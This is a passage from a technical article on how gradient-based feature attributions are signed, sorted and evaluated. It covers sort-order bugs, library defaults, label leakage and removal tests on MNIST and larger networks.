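| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Learned mask | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The benchmark does not report the absolute ranking's CPR or the signed ranking's CMD, but the published figures limit both. CPR and CMD are areas on the same curve, so a circuit's CPR cannot differ from 1 by more than its CMD. In GPT-2 Small, the absolute ranking from integrated gradients has a CMD of 0.03, so its CPR must lie between 0.97 and 1.03, well below the signed ranking's 1.85. The signed ranking's CMD must be at least 0.85, so each ranking would score much worse than the other on the measure it was not used for.

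Ordinary attribution patching shows the same pattern in Qwen as in the RoBERTa tests. Its signed ranking has a CPR of 0.26, slightly below random, but its absolute ranking has a CMD of 0.15, which implies a CPR of at least 0.85. The absolute scores find better-performing circuits than the signed ones, even though the signed ranking is meant to find such circuits. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between the baseline and the input, raises the signed ranking's CPR to 1.63. As with tokens, the averaging seems to improve the sign of the scores more than their size.

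Exact patching does not always perform best, partly because the effect of replacing one edge may not predict the effect of replacing many together. Mueller and colleagues also had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow.

*MIB* defines m as the logit of the counterfactual answer minus the logit of the original one. With the patching formula as printed, edges that support the original answer get negative scores, and edges that oppose it get the highest. Reversing m leaves f unchanged, because its numerator and denominator both change sign, but it reverses the signed ranking. The high CPR scores suggest that the benchmark's code uses the usual order, the right answer minus the wrong one. Anyone reimplementing the benchmark from the text should check the sign on an edge whose effect they have measured directly.

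### KL divergence as the metric

Zhang and colleagues include a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients that replaces the task metric with the KL divergence between the original and patched outputs. It needs no choice of right and wrong answers. The averaging is essential here, because the derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of answer k is

P_k − P_k(original)

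At the original input the two probabilities are equal, so every derivative is zero. Ordinary attribution patching, which takes its gradient there, would give every component a score of zero. Integrated gradients also takes gradients at points between the counterfactual and original inputs, where the probabilities differ.

These scores can still be positive or negative, but the sign means something different. With the same patching formula, a negative score means the component's original activation brings the output closer to the model's original distribution. A component that consistently pushes the model towards a wrong answer is part of that original behaviour, so it can get a negative score just like one that pushes towards the right answer.

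*Beyond Patching* mainly compares the patching methods with a new method that needs no counterfactual inputs, so it does not isolate how much performance drops when the metric is switched to KL divergence. The learned mask in MIB gives a rough idea of the drop. This method learns which edges to keep by minimising the KL divergence from the full model's output. In GPT-2 Small, its CMD of 0.03 equals that of integrated gradients, but its CPR is only 0.97, against 1.85 for integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the mask is trained to preserve the model's behaviour, and that objective gives no reason to leave out the opposing edges. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the metric may not account for the whole gap.

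## Sorting the scores in code

Once every feature has a single score, a program sorts the scores to produce the ranking. The sort is usually one line of code, and it can reverse the ranking without raising an error, even when the attributions are correct.

### Default sort order

PyTorch's *torch.argsort*, TensorFlow's *tf.argsort* and NumPy's *argsort* return the positions of the scores from lowest to highest. PyTorch's *torch.topk* and TensorFlow's *tf.math.top_k* return the k highest scores and their positions. Two programs with identical attributions can therefore select different features if one takes the first k positions from an argsort function and the other uses a top-k function.

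| Function | Default order | Order of equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| torch.argsort | Lowest first | Not guaranteed |
| numpy.argsort | Lowest first | Not guaranteed |
| tf.argsort | Lowest first | Original order for now, but the default may change |
| torch.topk | Highest first | May vary from call to call |
| tf.math.top_k | Highest first | Lower position first |

The three argsort functions can also sort in the opposite direction, but NumPy added this option only in version 2.5.0. Older code usually negates the scores before sorting or reads the result backwards, so the direction may depend on a single minus sign.

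These functions also sort along the last dimension of an array by default. If the attributions for an MNIST image are in a 28 × 28 grid, argsort ranks the pixels within each row separately, and torch.topk with k = 10 returns ten pixels from every row, 280 in all. The program has to flatten the grid into a list of 784 scores to rank the whole image.

### Loss or score, ascending or descending

PyTorch and TensorFlow return the derivative of whatever function the programmer supplies, without flipping its sign. With cross-entropy, features that support the label have a negative product of loss gradient and input in either framework. Subramanian and colleagues, who ranked negative gradients highest, write that the signs "could be inverted" depending on how the loss is implemented. That can happen only if the implementation returns a different function, such as the log-probability without its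 minus sign. Averaging the loss over a batch of 32 examples divides each example's gradient by 32 but does not change its sign.

For label 1 in the four-feature model, gradient times input is (−0.238, +0.358, −0.298, −0.179) for the loss and (2, −3, 2.5, 1.5) for the score. The table shows the resulting feature rankings.

| Function differentiated | Ascending sort | Descending sort |
|---|---|---|
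| Loss | Strongest supporting feature first: 3, 1, 4, 2 | Strongest opposing feature first: 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| Class score | Strongest opposing feature first: 2, 4, 1, 3 | Strongest supporting feature first: 3, 1, 4, 2 |

Differentiating the loss instead of the score reverses the feature order, and so does sorting ascending instead of descending. A program that does both puts the supporting features first, because the two reversals cancel. Negating the attributions before sorting adds another reversal.

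Code that relies on two reversals is correct but easy to break. Suppose a programmer selects the strongest supporting feature, feature 3, by taking the first entry of `torch.argsort` on the loss products. If a colleague replaces that line with `torch.topk` and `k = 1`, which looks like a tidier equivalent, the program selects feature 2, the only feature that opposes the label.

The two rows of the table are exact reverses of each other because the model has one output. With several classes, sorting by the loss products still gives the exact reverse of the order from the probability products, but switching from the loss to the logit can change the order in ways other than reversing it.

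When the loss itself needs explaining, signed attributions should be sorted in descending order, which puts supporting features last. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) looks for faults in sound recordings with a network that reconstructs each recording's spectrogram. The paper differentiates the reconstruction error to find the regions that contribute most to it. With a signed method, the most positive attributions should come first here because they mark the regions that raise the error.

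Negating the function doesn't change its absolute gradients, so only the sort direction can reverse the ranking. An ascending sort starts with the feature the function is least sensitive to.

### Three coding errors

Spearman's rank correlation measures how much an error changes a ranking. For n features without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two lists. It is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

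**A full reversal** gives a correlation of −1 and happens when the code contains one reversal too many or too few. No information is lost, so reading the ranking backwards fixes it. A good ranking in reverse does worse than random order in a removal test, so a researcher may wrongly blame the attribution method. A result far below random is a good reason to check the sort before judging the method.

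**Sorting signed values instead of sizes** puts some features in the wrong order. In the four-feature model, sorting the signed loss gradients in descending order gives 2, 4, 3, 1, whereas sorting by size gives 2, 1, 4, 3. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation between the two orders is +0.4. An ascending sort of the signed values gives −0.4, so changing the direction does not fix the error. The program has to take absolute values before it sorts.

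The correlation also depends on the label, because explaining label 0 instead of label 1 reverses the sign of every gradient. The descending sort would then have a correlation of −0.4. Over many examples in which the signs are unrelated to the sizes, the correlation averages about zero. The top of the list can still look right, as it does here for label 1, where feature 2 comes first in both orders. The problem is clearest at the bottom, where features with large negative gradients end up. For this reason, Cai and colleagues include a variant that ranks by size.

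**Reading sorted positions as ranks** is harder to spot. For the four loss products, argsort returns [2, 0, 3, 1]. Python counts from 0, so the third feature has the lowest product, followed by the first, the fourth and the second. The ranks, listed feature by feature, are [1, 3, 0, 2]. Both lists contain the same four numbers, so a program can use one in place of the other without failing. Someone who reads the argsort output as ranks will conclude that the second feature comes first, when it comes last. Applying argsort to its own output gives the ranks.

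How wrong the ranking is depends on the order of the scores. In the four-feature example, the misread list is the exact reverse of the correct ranks, so the error looks like a wrong sort direction. The correlation between the misread list and the correct ranks is −0.5 for the scores (3, 1, 2), an example in NumPy's documentation, and +0.83 for six scores in TensorFlow's documentation. For a long list in random order, it is close to zero. If the scores are already in ascending or descending order, the positions and the ranks are identical, so a test on a sorted list will miss the error.

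### Ties at zero and missing values

Many features can have a score of exactly zero, as the black pixels of an MNIST image do under gradient times input. By default, sorting in PyTorch and NumPy does not guarantee the order of tied scores, so two runs of a removal test could overwrite different pixels.

Ties matter when the cut-off falls among them. If 150 of the 784 pixels have non-zero scores, the top 10% by absolute value includes none of the pixels tied at zero. The top 30%, or 235 pixels, must include 85 of them, and which 85 is arbitrary. The selection of black pixels can affect the result if they are overwritten with the dataset mean, but not if they are overwritten with black.

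A stable sort keeps tied features in their original order, which makes the result repeatable but doesn't make the order of the tied features meaningful. In a flattened image, tied pixels near the top come before those near the bottom. In an example from TensorFlow's documentation, six of fourteen values tie for highest, and top_k with k = 3 returns the first three of them. Shuffling the features before a stable sort avoids this bias, and repeating the test with several shuffles shows how much the ties affect the result.

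When a prediction is very confident, rounding can turn all the loss gradients into exact zeros, so every score ties. Argsort still returns a normal-looking order, but counting the zero scores before sorting would reveal the tie.

Missing values can also end up at the top. Suppose a program divides each pixel's average attribution by its standard deviation over the dataset. A pixel with an attribution of zero in every image gives 0/0, which array libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch record as NaN ("not a number"). NumPy puts NaN values last whether it sorts in ascending order or uses its new descending option, but the older habit of sorting in ascending order and reversing the result puts them first.

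### Library defaults

Captum's Saliency method returns absolute gradients unless the user sets abs to False. This default hides sign errors. In the four-feature model, a descending sort gives 2, 1, 4, 3 whether the user differentiates the loss or the score. Captum's InputXGradient method has no option to drop the signs, so switching between the loss and the score reverses its ranking.

Both methods accept the model's forward function or any modification of it, including one that returns a loss. If the function returns one number per example, the user need not specify a target class. The label then appears only inside the user's function, and the returned attributions include neither the label nor the function.

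ferret, a Python library for explaining text classifiers, builds on these two methods and always differentiates logits. By default it uses InputXGradient and adds the products across each token's embedding, which keeps the sign. If the user turns off multiplication by the input, ferret switches to Saliency and inherits its absolute values, so the score becomes a sum of absolute derivatives. An option that appears to control only the multiplication therefore also removes the sign. Helpfully, ferret adds "(x Input)" to the method's name when it multiplies.

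By default, ferret's gradient method targets label 1, whatever the model predicts. If label 1 means "positive" in a sentiment model, the default scores for a negative review show which words support "positive". A user who takes them as an explanation of the prediction will probably read many of the signs backwards.

InterpretDL, a library for models built with the PaddlePaddle framework, lets the user choose between the gradients of the loss, the logit and the probability. Its shared code for input gradients uses the probability by default, but its integrated gradients code for text uses the logit. According to the documentation of the shared code, the options give similar results, though their absolute scale may differ. That is reasonable for absolute gradients in many cases. For signed attributions, the ordinary cross-entropy loss gives the opposite order to the probability, so anyone who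 selects the loss should test the sign first.

For language models, AllenNLP's *simple_gradient* method differentiates the loss and returns normalised gradients. Google's Learning Interpretability Tool uses colour to distinguish unsigned from signed scores, showing gradient norms on a purple scale from 0 to 1 and signed scores on a pink-to-green scale from −1 to 1.

The pixel-flipping test in Quantus replaces pixels with black and tracks the prediction, and a lower result is better. The package's PyPI description specifies descending order of attribution. The test keeps signs by default, so positive scores need to mark supporting pixels. With loss products, the test removes the opposing pixels first, and a sound attribution gets a poor result. Negating the loss products fixes this, but setting the test's abs option to True does not, because that mixes supporting and opposing pixels.

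Even the examples for Quantus treat signs differently. The example in its documentation calls Captum's Saliency with absolute values, while a Quantus tutorial wraps the same method in a function whose abs option is False by default. Researchers who copied different examples could both report results for "Saliency" but have ranked different quantities.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that studies should report a ranking together with its assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist. Their survey is organised around five choices, such as the baseline and the path of integration, and for classification it treats the explained function as a logit. For loss gradients, a useful report would also name the function and label, state whether and when the code took absolute values, and give the sort direction. Without these details, a reader cannot tell which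 end of the list holds the supporting features.

### Tests to run first

A linear model with known weights can test the whole program in a few seconds. As Sundararajan and colleagues note, the gradient of a feature in a linear model equals its coefficient, so the right answer is known in advance. The four-feature model should give these results for label 1:

- gradient of the score: (2, −3, 0.5, −1)
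- gradient of the loss: (−0.238, +0.358, −0.060, +0.119)
- order by gradient times input, supporting features first: 3, 1, 4, 2
- order by absolute gradient, largest first: 2, 1, 4, 3

The test should use the same code for attribution and sorting as the real experiment. It also needs weights and inputs of both signs, because a model with only positive numbers gives the same score-based ranking whether or not the code takes absolute values. Adding a case with the scores (3, 1, 2) distinguishes sorting in the wrong direction from misreading positions as ranks. The correct ranks, in ascending order, are [2, 0, 1]. Sorting in descending order gives [0, 2, 1], and misreading positions as ranks gives [1, 2, 0].

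A quick check on the real network is to compute gradient times input for both the loss and the probability of the same label. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores should be −1, apart from ties and rounding. If it is +1, either the code is taking absolute values somewhere or one of the functions has an extra minus sign.

The last test is to remove the top-ranked feature and run the network again. Ancona and colleagues use this operation as a benchmark for attribution methods. In the four-feature model, a correct ranking by gradient times input puts feature 3 first, and removing it lowers the probability of label 1 from 0.881 to 0.378. A reversed ranking puts feature 2 first, and removing that feature instead raises the probability to 0.993.

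In a deep network, one example is not enough, because the gradient may poorly predict the effect of removing a feature. Repeating the test on about a hundred examples and counting how often the probability falls gives a clearer answer. If removing a single pixel has too little effect to measure, the experimenter can remove a small group instead. Ancona and colleagues warn that the number of features removed together strongly influences the result, so the group should stay the same size throughout.

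Removing the bottom feature as well makes a reversed ranking easier to recognise. *Learn to Rank* (2026) does this on a larger scale, removing image regions from each end of the ranking in turn and comparing the areas under the two accuracy curves. With a good ranking, the area is smaller when the top regions are removed first. Reversing the ranking swaps the two areas, so their difference changes sign.

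For absolute gradients, a small change to the feature is a fairer test than removal. Raising feature 2 by 0.01 changes the score by −0.03, while raising feature 3 by the same amount changes it by 0.005. This is consistent with the absolute ranking, where feature 2 is first and feature 3 is last.

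## Removing ranked features from a trained model

The simplest removal test does not change the network's weights. Subramanian and colleagues ran this test on the three loss-gradient formulas and found that removing the highest-ranked features could push performance well below chance, and removing the lowest-ranked ones could raise it above its level on intact inputs. Neither anomaly occurred with the absolute gradient, which suggests that the sign is responsible.

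### The experiments of Subramanian and colleagues

For images, they kept only the 0s and 1s of MNIST and trained five copies of a small network from PyTorch's examples, with one output per digit. The copies averaged 99.99% accuracy (99.95% according to the paper's appendix). For sound, they trained four copies of a published network that detects singing, which has a single sigmoid output. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random excerpt with singing scores higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and the copies averaged 0.961.

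They differentiated the cross-entropy loss for the true label. They ranked the most negative values highest for the raw gradient and gradient times input, and the largest values highest for the absolute gradient. They then replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the features with the dataset mean. Finally, they replaced all but two of the 784 pixels in an image, or all but 100 of the 9,200 values in a sound excerpt.

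The table gives the accuracy on two-class MNIST when they removed the highest-ranked pixels.

| Pixels removed | Random order | Absolute gradient | Raw gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.955 | 0.741 | 0.566 |
| 30% | 0.999 | 0.671 | 0.435 | 0.220 |
| 50% | 0.998 | 0.553 | 0.430 | 0.219 |
| 70% | 0.998 | 0.539 | 0.411 | 0.213 |
| 90% | 0.946 | 0.537 | 0.348 | 0.204 |
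| All but two | 0.550 | 0.537 | 0.531 | 0.441 |

Removing the lowest-ranked pixels barely reduced accuracy. It stayed at 0.999 for the absolute gradient and rounded to 1.0 for both signed rankings until 90% of the pixels were gone. With only two pixels left, accuracy was 0.975 for the absolute gradient, 0.995 for the raw gradient and 0.999 for gradient times input.

The rise from 99.95% to 100% amounts to only about one image per network, because the test set has 2,115 zeros and ones. The singing detector gives better evidence because it had more room to improve. Removing the values ranked lowest by raw gradient also raised its AUROC above the original level, while using the absolute gradient lowered it well below that level.

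### Accuracy below chance

Subramanian and colleagues infer from the low accuracies that the altered inputs consistently make the classifier predict the wrong label. One can infer a fuller explanation from the formulas, but the team did not test it.

When pixels are removed in order of absolute gradient, accuracy levels off at 0.537. The test set has 1,135 ones and 980 zeros, so labelling every image a one would give the same accuracy. The absolute ranking removes pixels that support the true label along with pixels that oppose it. Once both kinds are grey, the network gives every image the same answer, probably because the images are then so similar.

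Removing pixels by signed ranking takes out the supporting pixels first and leaves the opposing ones. With two classes, evidence against a 1 is evidence for a 0, so the network switches to the other digit instead of becoming uncertain, and accuracy can fall to 0.204. With all but two pixels removed, most of the opposing evidence is gone too, and accuracy rises back towards the share of the larger class. The singing detector's AUROC also recovered at high removal levels, which Subramanian and colleagues explain in the same way.

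The four-feature model shows the same pattern. Suppose 100 inputs are identical to the one used so far, and 88 have label 1 and 12 have label 0, in line with the model's probability of 0.881. The model predicts label 1 for all of them and gets 88 right. We then remove one feature from each input by setting it to zero, choosing the feature by gradient times input for the true label.

- **Strongest supporter removed.** The 88 inputs with label 1 lose feature 3, and the score falls from 2 to −0.5. The 12 with label 0 lose feature 2, and the score rises to 5. All 100 predictions are wrong.
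- **Strongest opposer removed.** The two groups swap features, so the 88 lose feature 2 and the 12 lose feature 3. All 100 predictions are right, and the average loss falls from 0.37 to 0.06.

The two groups differ only in their labels, and the label reaches the model through the choice of feature to remove. This cannot happen in a two-class network if features are ranked by absolute gradient, because switching the label does not change their ranking. All 100 inputs would lose the same feature and get the same prediction, which would be right for either 88 or 12 of them.

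### Label leakage

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this effect label leakage. They prove that if an attribution method uses the true label, its highest-ranked features can predict that label better than the full set of features does. As in the example, features that lower the probability of the true label get low scores, so keeping only the top-ranked features removes the evidence against that label. In their hypothetical case, a patient's discharge summary implies a 55% chance of readmission to hospital, but the chance may appear to be 80% if an explanation drops the word "denies" from "pt denies chest pain".

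They looked for leakage in three medical tasks, which used heart traces, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. For each task, they trained a single evaluation model on randomly masked inputs so that it would be used to missing features, then gave it only the highest-ranked features. In each task, for many of the seven attribution methods they tested with the true label, the model did better with a subset of the features than with all of them.

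The excess might also mean that the evaluation model was more accurate on small sets of features. This was checked using methods that ignore the label and score features by how well they preserve the whole predicted distribution. Such methods provably cannot leak on average, so any excess they show must come from errors in the evaluation model. They showed a little excess, but less than the label-based methods did, so leakage is the more likely cause of most of the excess in the label-based methods.

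Subramanian and colleagues used the true label, so their signed rankings could leak it. Using the predicted label instead would change the ranking only for images that the network misclassifies, about 0.05% of the two-class test set. This could change the accuracies in the table by at most about 0.0005, so the drop to 0.204 would remain. The small rise above the original accuracy would probably disappear, because removing features that count against a wrong prediction makes the network more confident in that prediction.

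A ranking that uses the network's own prediction and keeps the sign is therefore enough to produce the below-chance accuracy, without the true label. Jethani and colleagues found that using the predicted label causes no leakage on average, but for some inputs the top-ranked features make the prediction look more certain than it is. In their example, a clinician reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. If the model puts the risk of death at 52% and the highlights all support that prediction, the clinician misses opposing evidence that could matter for the patient's care.

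The favoured remedy, scoring features by the whole distribution, was not clearly better. When the other methods used the predicted label, a distribution-based method scored best on the heart traces and the retinal photographs, while two label-based methods tied for best on the discharge summaries. The lead on the heart traces (−0.068 against −0.069) was well within the margin of error.

They also accept that explaining one class is useful when that class is the same for every input, for example to learn which parts of a molecule make it inhibit a bacterium. Using a fixed class would also prevent the ranking from revealing the answer on MNIST. If the experimenter removed the features that support "1" from every image, the network would tend towards answering "0" for all of them, and accuracy would approach 0.463, the share of zeros.

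Leakage also affects how to interpret the two surviving pixels. They were white pixels near the centre for a 1 and off-centre for a 0, and all three formulas selected the same ones. Subramanian and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks rely too much on a small cluster of pixels. But the ranking chose those pixels using gradients that depend on all 784, so their positions can carry information about the rest of the image. This holds even for the absolute gradient, which reached 0.975 with two pixels without using the label. A network that classifies an image correctly from two white dots on grey is evidently sensitive to them, but this does not show that it used only those two in the intact image.

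### Changing the replacement value

In a further experiment with the raw gradient, Subramanian and colleagues replaced the removed features with the lowest or highest possible input value instead of the mean. The minimum gave roughly the same curves as the mean. The maximum reversed them, so removing the highest-ranked features did little harm, while removing the lowest-ranked ones did a lot.

The first-order estimate of the change in loss, g(b − x), explains the reversal. Here g is the loss gradient, b is the replacement value and x is the original value. MNIST pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with a mean of about 0.13. The table shows b − x, the amount by which each replacement changes a pixel.

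| Replacement | Black pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean, 0.13 | +0.13 | −0.87 |
| Maximum, 1 | +1 | 0 |

The raw ranking starts with the most negative gradients. Replacing a white pixel that has a negative gradient with the minimum or the mean darkens it, which raises the loss. Replacing pixels with the maximum leaves white ones unchanged and brightens black ones, which lowers the loss if their gradient is negative. These effects reverse for the pixels at the bottom of the ranking, which have positive gradients. A raw gradient ranking therefore puts the supporting features first only when the replacement value is lower than most of the values that matter.

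Subramanian and colleagues suggest instead that the network needs the edge between white and dark pixels. They show an image of a 1 in which they replaced the lowest-ranked 90% of pixels. With the mean as the replacement value, a few white pixels stood out against grey and the network predicted "1". With the maximum, the same pixels disappeared into a white background and it predicted "0". When they replaced the highest-ranked 90% instead, only the maximum preserved the edge, and the network predicted "1" with the maximum and "0" with the mean.

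The two explanations are compatible. A first-order estimate can give the direction of the change, but replacing 700 pixels moves the image much too far for the gradient to describe how the network responds. Edges don't fully explain the results either, because with two white pixels left, changing the background from the mean to black sharpened the contrast but lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 78.7%.

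The estimate also helps explain why gradient times input beats the raw gradient in Subramanian and colleagues' tests, a question they left open. They used PyTorch's example models for MNIST. The usual code for this example, which CERN's *Classifier for the MNIST dataset using PyTorch* reproduces, subtracts 0.1307 from every pixel and divides by 0.3081. A PyTorch forum thread, *In the Examples, why they are using transforms.Normalize((0.1307,), (0.3081,)*, identifies these numbers as the mean and standard deviation of the training images. If Subramanian and colleagues kept this step, their replacement value, the dataset mean, was zero in the network's input. Gradient times input also uses zero as its baseline, so its ranking would exactly match the order of the estimated increases in the loss.

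Brightening a black pixel in the middle of a 0 would make the digit look more like a 1. The pixel's loss gradient is therefore positive, and the raw ranking puts it near the bottom. But a black pixel has a value of −0.42 after normalisation, so its gradient-times-input product is negative. This correctly marks the pixel as supporting the 0, since turning it grey weakens the evidence for that digit. The raw gradient also doesn't account for how far replacement moves a pixel's value, which is 2.82 units for a white pixel and only 0.42 for a black one.

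The models they used suggest that their code normalised the images, but gradient times input should have an advantage even without normalisation. Black pixels would then have a product of zero and fall in the middle of the ranking. The raw ranking would still place many black pixels with negative gradients at the top, and replacing those pixels slightly lowers the loss. With normalisation, the attribution would match the test exactly rather than approximately.

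So gradient times input scores best partly because the test uses the same baseline as the method. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) deliberately demonstrates this bias. On MNIST, explanations that represent missing features by default values scored best when the test replaced removed pixels with zeros. When the test instead used a surrogate model trained to handle missing features, explanations based on that surrogate scored best.

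*Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the problem extends to large networks. It tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the removed pixels with noise, constants such as zero or the mean, local averages, shuffled pixels, or versions that kept part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. The paper also finds that, even for linear models, the best method in theory changes with the replacement.

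There is probably no replacement value that is neutral between methods. Cai and colleagues argue for using each attribution's own baseline instead, because an attribution expresses a contribution relative to that baseline and testing it with another value introduces bias. Their argument is convincing for gradient times input, which estimates the effect of replacing a feature with a particular value. It does not help in choosing a value for the raw and absolute gradients, which have no baseline.

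### Results with ten digits

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with all ten digits, where the original accuracy was 99.03%.

| Pixels removed | Highest first, absolute | Highest first, raw | Lowest first, absolute | Lowest first, raw | Lowest first, gradient times input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.984 |
| 30% | 0.368 | 0.459 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.928 |
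| 50% | 0.252 | 0.416 | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.730 |
| 70% | 0.188 | 0.362 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.993 | 0.427 |
| 90% | 0.140 | 0.224 | 0.772 | 0.892 | 0.984 | 0.205 |
| All but two | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.150 | 0.220 | 0.265 | 0.119 |

The table omits the results for gradient times input with the highest-ranked pixels removed. At all six levels, the published figures are identical to those for another model in the paper, a two-class network with a single output, so they are almost certainly a copying error.

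When 30% to 90% of the pixels are removed, highest-ranked first, the absolute gradient's ranking lowers accuracy more than the raw gradient's, the reverse of the two-class result. With only two pixels left, accuracy is almost the same under both. The raw gradient's accuracy barely differs from the two-digit case, at 0.459 and 0.416 for 30% and 50% removal, against 0.435 and 0.430 with two digits. The absolute ranking, however, can now push accuracy much lower, because a network that gives the same answer for every image is right at most 11.35% of the time with ten digits, compared with 53.7% with two. The raw gradient's advantage on two-class MNIST therefore came largely from having only two classes, and it does not show that signed gradients identify important pixels better in general.

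The rise above the original accuracy is easier to see with ten digits. Removing the 10% of pixels ranked lowest by raw gradient raised accuracy from 99.03% to 99.6%, cutting errors from about 97 in 10,000 images to about 40. Label leakage is the likely cause, and repeating the test with the predicted label would test this. As before, the choice of label can affect only the images that the network originally got wrong, so leakage can account for a difference of at most one percentage point. It cannot explain why accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels is 98.4% with gradient times input, compared with 89.2% with the raw gradient and 77.2% with the absolute gradient.

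These are still small networks on easy tasks, and the order can be different on ImageNet. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, tested eight attribution methods on six image classifiers with three replacement values, removing square patches from both ends of the ranking. Gradient times input came last in all 18 combinations, behind even the plain gradient. The paper credits the plain gradient to Simonyan and colleagues, whose version takes absolute values. In ResNet-18 with zero as the replacement, gradient times input scored 8.2 and the plain gradient 11.5, where higher is better. So a method that shares the test's baseline can still do badly when the gradient is a poor guide to large changes. Combining about a thousand pixel scores into one per patch may also have hurt the signed method more, since positive and negative errors can hide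 a real effect.

### Optimising the removal score directly

A removal test depends only on the order of the features, so one can search directly for the order with the best score, without computing attributions. Wang and Wang's method, TRACE, does this for images divided into 49 patches. It looks for a ranking that keeps the class probability high for as long as possible when the least important patches are removed first, and makes it fall as fast as possible when the most important are removed first. Finding the best order exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for many patches. They therefore use simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two patches and occasionally accepts a worse order to avoid getting stuck. On a smaller problem with 16 patches, they showed that the result was very close to the theoretical limit.

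On the ResNet-18 test, gradient times input scored 8.2 and TRACE scored 31.7. Grad-CAM, the best existing method, scored 16.2, about half of TRACE's score. Wang and Wang also found that the class output can rise substantially when unimportant patches are removed first. The improvement that Subramanian and colleagues noticed on MNIST can therefore occur in large networks too, if the ranking is good enough to find the patches that oppose the class.

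Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, take the same approach to decision trees, which predict by a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. They use the two most common removal scores. The deletion score is the average output as the top features disappear, and should be low. The insertion score is the average output as the top features return to an empty input, and should be high. They link both to a single objective, which is to choose the set of features S that maximises

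½ · (f(S) − f(all features except S))

where f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. A good S therefore gives a high output on its own, and the features left out of it give a low one.

This objective favors signed rankings by construction. For the score of the four-feature model, the best set contains the three supporters, features 1, 3 and 4. The output is 5 with these features alone and −4 with only feature 2, so the objective is 4.5. A ranking by gradient times input puts these three on top. A ranking by absolute gradient starts with feature 2, and no set taken from its top scores above 1.5, the value for all four features together. The choice of insertion and deletion scores therefore largely determines the result of comparing an absolute ranking with a signed one, at least where the signs are accurate.

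Li and colleagues prove a limit on methods whose scores depend linearly on the model's outputs for all the subsets of features, as Shapley values do. With more than three features, there are always two sets for which the scores predict no better than chance which has the higher objective. Intuitively, a model with N features has 2^N subsets, and N numbers cannot preserve all the differences between them. Gradient times input is computed from derivatives rather than subsets, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but it also reduces the model to N numbers. Li and colleagues avoid the limit by increasing the objective step by step and averaging the gradients from those steps. In classification tasks, this gave clearly better insertion scores than Shapley values and related methods, and competitive deletion scores.

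One can also adapt the model, rather than the ranking, to the test. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) turns the insertion and deletion scores into extra terms in the training loss, so that the network learns to respond to removal in ways that improve these scores.

Cai and colleagues treat this as an objection to testing without retraining. They argue that a search for the largest change in the prediction optimises the manipulation and no longer reflects how the model behaves. Wang and Wang instead see the optimised order as the correct explanation of how removing features affects the prediction, because it comes directly from the model's outputs, but they end by asking whether it is the explanation people want.

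Both views have merit, depending on the purpose of the ranking. If the goal is to remove features, the right order is by definition the one that best predicts the effect of removal. If the goal is to learn what the network relies on in ordinary images, the optimised order is suspect, because the search can exploit any strange reaction the network has to partly erased images. Gradient rankings are less suspect because they are not fitted to the removal test. Signed gradient rankings are still open to some suspicion, because choosing the pixels with the largest g(b − x) resembles an adversarial attack, which changes an input in the direction that raises the loss. Some of the fall to 0.204 on MNIST may therefore reflect the network's weakness against such attacks rather than a loss of evidence.

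### Unnatural inputs

Brocki and Chung's concern about overwritten pixels also applies here. Accuracy may drop because an image looks unfamiliar to the model rather than because information is missing, so a ranking that produces less familiar images would look better than it is.

Removing features in random order gives a rough check on whether removal itself lowers accuracy. With two digits, randomly removing 70% of the pixels left accuracy at 0.998, so neither the grey pixels nor the lost information did much harm. The drop to 0.213 under gradient times input must therefore come from which pixels were removed. With ten digits, random removal of 70% already lowers accuracy to 0.427, so the same reasoning fails. We can't tell how much of that drop is due to the model's unfamiliarity with greyed images.

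Wang and Wang separate the two causes by varying the size of the removed patches. They replaced the same share of an image with zeros each time, in randomly placed squares from 1 to 32 pixels wide. The probability fell faster with small squares, so removing scattered single pixels evidently disturbs the network far more than removing a few large squares. Blurring the areas instead disturbed the network less, but a blurred area still shows some of what it is supposed to hide. With large patches, the difference between zeros and blurring became small, which suggests that large patches control both problems. Wang and Wang recommend removing patches and report that the replacement value then hardly matters. The instability described in *Back to the Baseline* may therefore be less serious for tests that use large patches.

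Wang and Wang also found that an order optimised only to make the probability collapse quickly did very badly when the lowest-ranked patches were removed first, because the probability again dropped rapidly. An order can score well in highest-first removal just by confusing the network, but to score well in lowest-first removal it has to keep the prediction intact despite that confusion. Wang and Wang therefore trust lowest-first removal much more than highest-first removal, and prefer the difference between the two. By this standard, the best evidence for gradient times input on MNIST is the 98.4% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels left, rather than the drop below chance.

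Others try to make the altered inputs more natural. For text, *Double Trouble* (2021) includes a test in which the language model BERT suggests a replacement for each removed word. For decision trees, filling in missing features independently of the remaining ones can create combinations that never occur in the data, so Li and colleagues instead use the proportions of training examples in each branch as an approximation. Plausible replacements have the same problem as the blurred patch, since BERT may well suggest a word with the same meaning. Cai and colleagues add that the experimenter cannot precisely control the replacement when a generative model produces it, which makes the test harder to interpret.

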